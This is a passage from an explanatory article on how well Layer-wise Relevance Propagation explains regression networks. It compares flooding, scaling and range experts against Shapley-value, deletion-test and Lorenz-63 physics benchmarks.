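In the hand-built auction network, each share was off by 7.2 with flooding and 38.1 with scaling, so flooding's squared error was 96% lower. In the trained networks for *max*, restructuring reduced the error by only 10% to 20%. The hand-built network keeps the average bid and the difference between the bids in separate neurons, and training doesn't necessarily separate them.

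The larger advantage of restructuring in networks with only 20 hidden neurons fits this explanation, but Letzgus and colleagues give no figures for it.

The benchmark also provides only limited evidence about how to choose reference activations. Scaling is equivalent to using proportional reference activations if the propagation rules leave out the biases, so comparing restructuring with scaling amounts to comparing flooding with one alternative. The researchers didn't test others, such as applying the flooding level to each neuron's contribution instead of its activation.

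### One answer among several

The clipped Shapley values depend on the choices to replace missing features with zero and to clip the function at the reference value. These choices appear to account for some of the measured error, because scaling had a larger error on *linear* than on *max* or *friedman* for every reference value, even though a linear function should be the easiest to explain.

This can happen in the linear house model. For the price of 1,200 and a reference value of 1,000, the clipped Shapley values are 100 for size and 100 for rooms. Scaling gives 133 for size, 50 for rooms and 17 for the constant. Since size contributed 800 to the price and rooms 300, many people would find the scaled shares more sensible, but the benchmark would count their difference from the Shapley values as an error.

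Using zero for missing features also suits LRP, because a feature with an average value has a standardised value of zero, and both LRP and the Shapley calculation then attribute nothing to it. If the Shapley calculation took its missing values from real cases near the reference value, the correct answers would change. In the auction, using reference bids of 900 and 1,000 changed the correct answers from 100 and 0 to 150 and −50. The benchmark therefore measures how close a method comes to one of the defensible sets of answers.

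Clipping also restricts which cases can be scored. Letzgus and colleagues kept only cases with a reference value between zero and the prediction, so they did not test the modified flooding rule on predictions below the reference value.

The benchmark networks were also much shallower than the face-age network, and the propagation rules were different. Because these networks had only one hidden layer, the benchmark can't show whether a reference value added near the output still leads to accurate attributions after propagation through many more layers.

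### Replacing features one at a time

To evaluate range experts, Letzgus and colleagues used a different score that doesn't require a known correct answer. They copied feature values from a second input into the first, one at a time, starting with the feature that had the highest attribution. If the attributions identify the right features, the output should fall quickly.

For classifiers, researchers usually report the area under the resulting curve. Hama, Mase and Owen (2023), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, derived a formula for this area and proposed a version for regression. The regression version, called the area between the curves (ABC), measures the area between the curve and a straight line from the first output to the last. The straight line represents a random order.

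For example, the house of 100 square metres and three rooms is priced at 1,200, and a second house of 62.5 square metres and four rooms is priced at 1,000. In the linear model, size has an attribution of 300 and the number of rooms has −100. Replacing the size with that of the second house lowers the price to 900, and then replacing the number of rooms raises it to 1,000. Halfway through, the straight line is at 1,100, so the curve is 200 below it. If the whole sequence has a length of 1, the area between the curve and the line is 100.

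In the opposite order, the price first rises to 1,300, which is 200 above the line, giving another area of 100. Letzgus and colleagues add the two areas and divide the sum by the distance between the two cases. If this distance is the difference in output, which is 200 here, the score is 1. Attributions that ranked rooms first would score −1.

When features interact, the average over random orders may deviate from the straight line. The reverse of a random order is also random, so adding both orders cancels the deviations, and random attributions score zero on average.

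The second input has to suit the reference value. Letzgus and colleagues drew it from real examples whose output was at the reference value, and averaged over several draws. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that such curves depend on the replacement values. The intermediate inputs may be unrealistic, such as an image with half its pixels from one digit and half from another. Higgs and colleagues suggest replacing physically related groups of features together to avoid impossible combinations.

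A more basic limitation is that the score depends only on the order of the features. Scaling by a positive factor doesn't change this order, so scaled LRP scores the same as unmodified LRP. Shifting doesn't change it either, if one sorts the features by signed attribution, yet shifting had by far the largest errors in the first benchmark. In the auction, flooding's 92.8 and 7.2 would score the same as scaling's 61.9 and 38.1. The house owner can therefore learn from a high score which features matter most, but not whether the dollar amounts are right.

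The explanation that scores best can also differ between the two benchmarks. Hama and colleagues show that sorting features by their Shapley values gives the best order for tests like the second benchmark when the model is a monotone function of an additive model, such as logistic regression, but not always for other models. For those other models, another method could score better on the second benchmark than the attributions treated as correct in the first.

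### How range experts scored

Letzgus and colleagues trained three range experts for each of five datasets and evaluated examples from the top range. The table shows how much each method's ABC score improved compared with the same method without range experts. For LRP, the ± values are standard deviations over five training runs.

| Dataset | Improvement with LRP | Improvement with integrated gradients |
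|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 50.7% ± 3.5 | 7.2% |
| Wine | 19.8% ± 1.2 | 10.6% |
| *friedman* | 12.6% ± 0.4 | 1.9% |
| *california* | 2.5% ± 0.9 | 9.7% |
| *diabetes* | 3.8% ± 1.6 | 4.4% |

All ten results show an improvement, but its size varies widely. LRP gained much more than integrated gradients on the first three datasets and less on the last two. Letzgus and colleagues attribute the large gains to the fact that LRP initially had no reference, whereas integrated gradients already started from the mean of the inputs.

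Percentages don't show which method scored higher. For the digits, the paper also gives the scores themselves, for different numbers of experts and with both images in each pair from the same output range.

| Experts | LRP | LRP with experts | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| 6 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
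| 9 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 1.32 | 1.36 |

With three experts, the LRP score rises from 0.40 to 0.56, which is an improvement of 40% rather than the reported 50.7%. The two results may cover different images, since the 50.7% is for the top range only, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. For integrated gradients, the rise from 0.93 to 1.00 agrees well with the reported 7.2%.

Using more experts generally improved LRP. The scores in different rows aren't strictly comparable, because narrower ranges change the pairs of images, and the scores without experts also rise. Using five experts improved LRP by 49%, even though the experts' boundaries didn't match the boundaries between digits. This is encouraging for users who don't know where a model's behaviour changes.

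In every row, integrated gradients without range experts scored higher than LRP with range experts, and the gap was larger than the improvement from adding the experts to LRP. The test may favour integrated gradients, because it changes one input into another and integrated gradients measures such a change. Even so, these scores give no reason to choose LRP with range experts for this network if there is enough compute to run integrated gradients.

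A second test on the digits checked the reference values more directly. Letzgus and colleagues trained six experts and subtracted the attributions of the lower ranges from the full explanation, so that only evidence for the higher output values should remain. They then set pixels to zero, starting with the highest remaining attribution. If the remaining evidence explains why the output is above 0.5, for example, removing it should lower the output to about 0.5 and no further at first. The average curves leveled off near the reference values. The plateaus didn't cluster around the boundaries between digits, which suggests that the experts also picked up effects within each digit. Letzgus and colleagues reported this result for only one dataset and gave no numerical score.

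Neither test checks the amounts assigned to individual features. For range experts, only the simulated wind-turbine fault does so.

### Correct answers from known equations

Higgs and colleagues derived the correct answers from physics in their August 2026 study of the Lorenz-63 system, which they have submitted to a journal. The network uses the system's current state, which consists of three numbers, to predict its state 0.25 time units later. It has hidden layers of 128, 64 and 64 ReLU neurons and accounts for 99.99% of the variation in the test data.

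The equations give the true derivative of the later state with respect to the current one, without using the network. The researchers turned this derivative into three reference explanations:

- The derivative alone is the reference for sensitivity analysis.
- The derivative times the current state is the reference for gradient times input and LRP.
- The derivative averaged along a path from a chosen state is the reference for integrated gradients and Shapley values.

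They compared seven methods with these references at 500 points, checking the signs, the most important variable, the ranking and the magnitudes. Each family of methods agreed best with its own reference. For the two attribution families, the signs agreed in 90% to 100% of cases with the matching reference and in 65% to 76% with the other. The difference was clearer for magnitudes, where correlations were 0.86 to 0.99 with the matching reference (excluding LRP-α1β0) and 0.19 to 0.33 with the other.

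LRP-ε and LRP-γ did well, but the choice of reference almost guaranteed this. The reference is gradient times input, computed with the true derivative instead of the network's. In a ReLU network, LRP-ε nearly equals gradient times input, so it should be close to the reference wherever the network has learned the right derivative. A low score for LRP-α1β0 shows that this rule measures something different from the reference, which doesn't necessarily make its answer wrong. Higgs and colleagues treat each reference as a ground truth only for the methods it matches.

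LRP-α1β0 had a large effect even though the researchers used it only in the penultimate layer, with LRP-ε (ε = 0.1) in all the others. This change lowered the correlation with gradient times input from 0.95 to 0.68, and from 0.90 to 0.50 for the absolute values. Higgs and colleagues say that regression still needs a theoretical basis for choosing LRP rules.

The study also shows that standardising the data changes the meaning of LRP-0's built-in reference, an input of zeros. In the Lorenz system's original coordinates, this input is a state the system never visits. After standardisation, it is the average state, which may also be unrealistic, but departures from it are easier to interpret. Standardising the outputs has a similar effect on the total relevance, because an output of zero then represents the average value, much as it did when the brain-age researchers set the output bias to the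 mean age.

Higgs and colleagues also moved the reference for integrated gradients from the average state to an extreme state at the edge of one wing of the butterfly-shaped Lorenz attractor. The scores fell almost to zero near the new reference and grew towards the other wing. A variable may therefore appear important only because it is far from its reference value. The study supports the general case for choosing a reference, but it didn't test restructuring, flooding or range experts as ways of applying one.

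### Comparisons still to be made

Neither benchmark appears to have been independently replicated, and no published study appears to compare flooding with range experts. Both benchmarks include datasets called *friedman* and *diabetes*, but their results can't be combined because they used different networks and different measures. Restructuring reduced the squared error on *friedman*, which depends on the amounts assigned to the features, by about 34% relative to scaling. Range experts improved the ABC score, which measures only the order of the features, by 12.6%.

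A direct comparison would take little compute, since one could train a single set of small networks, apply both methods to them, and report both the squared error and the ABC score. Including integrated gradients, with a real example near the reference value as the baseline, would show whether LRP needs these modifications on small problems. For predictions below the reference value, one could compute Shapley values from real examples instead of clipping the function.

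Neither of the papers that introduced these methods reports an experiment with users. Letzgus and colleagues leave such experiments to future work and ask whether attributions to input features help people, or whether people need more structured explanations. They also propose measuring how much users gain from attributions in the original units and from being able to choose the reference value. Higgs and colleagues expect that many decision makers won't look at attribution maps, and recommend giving them short summaries that the decision makers help design.
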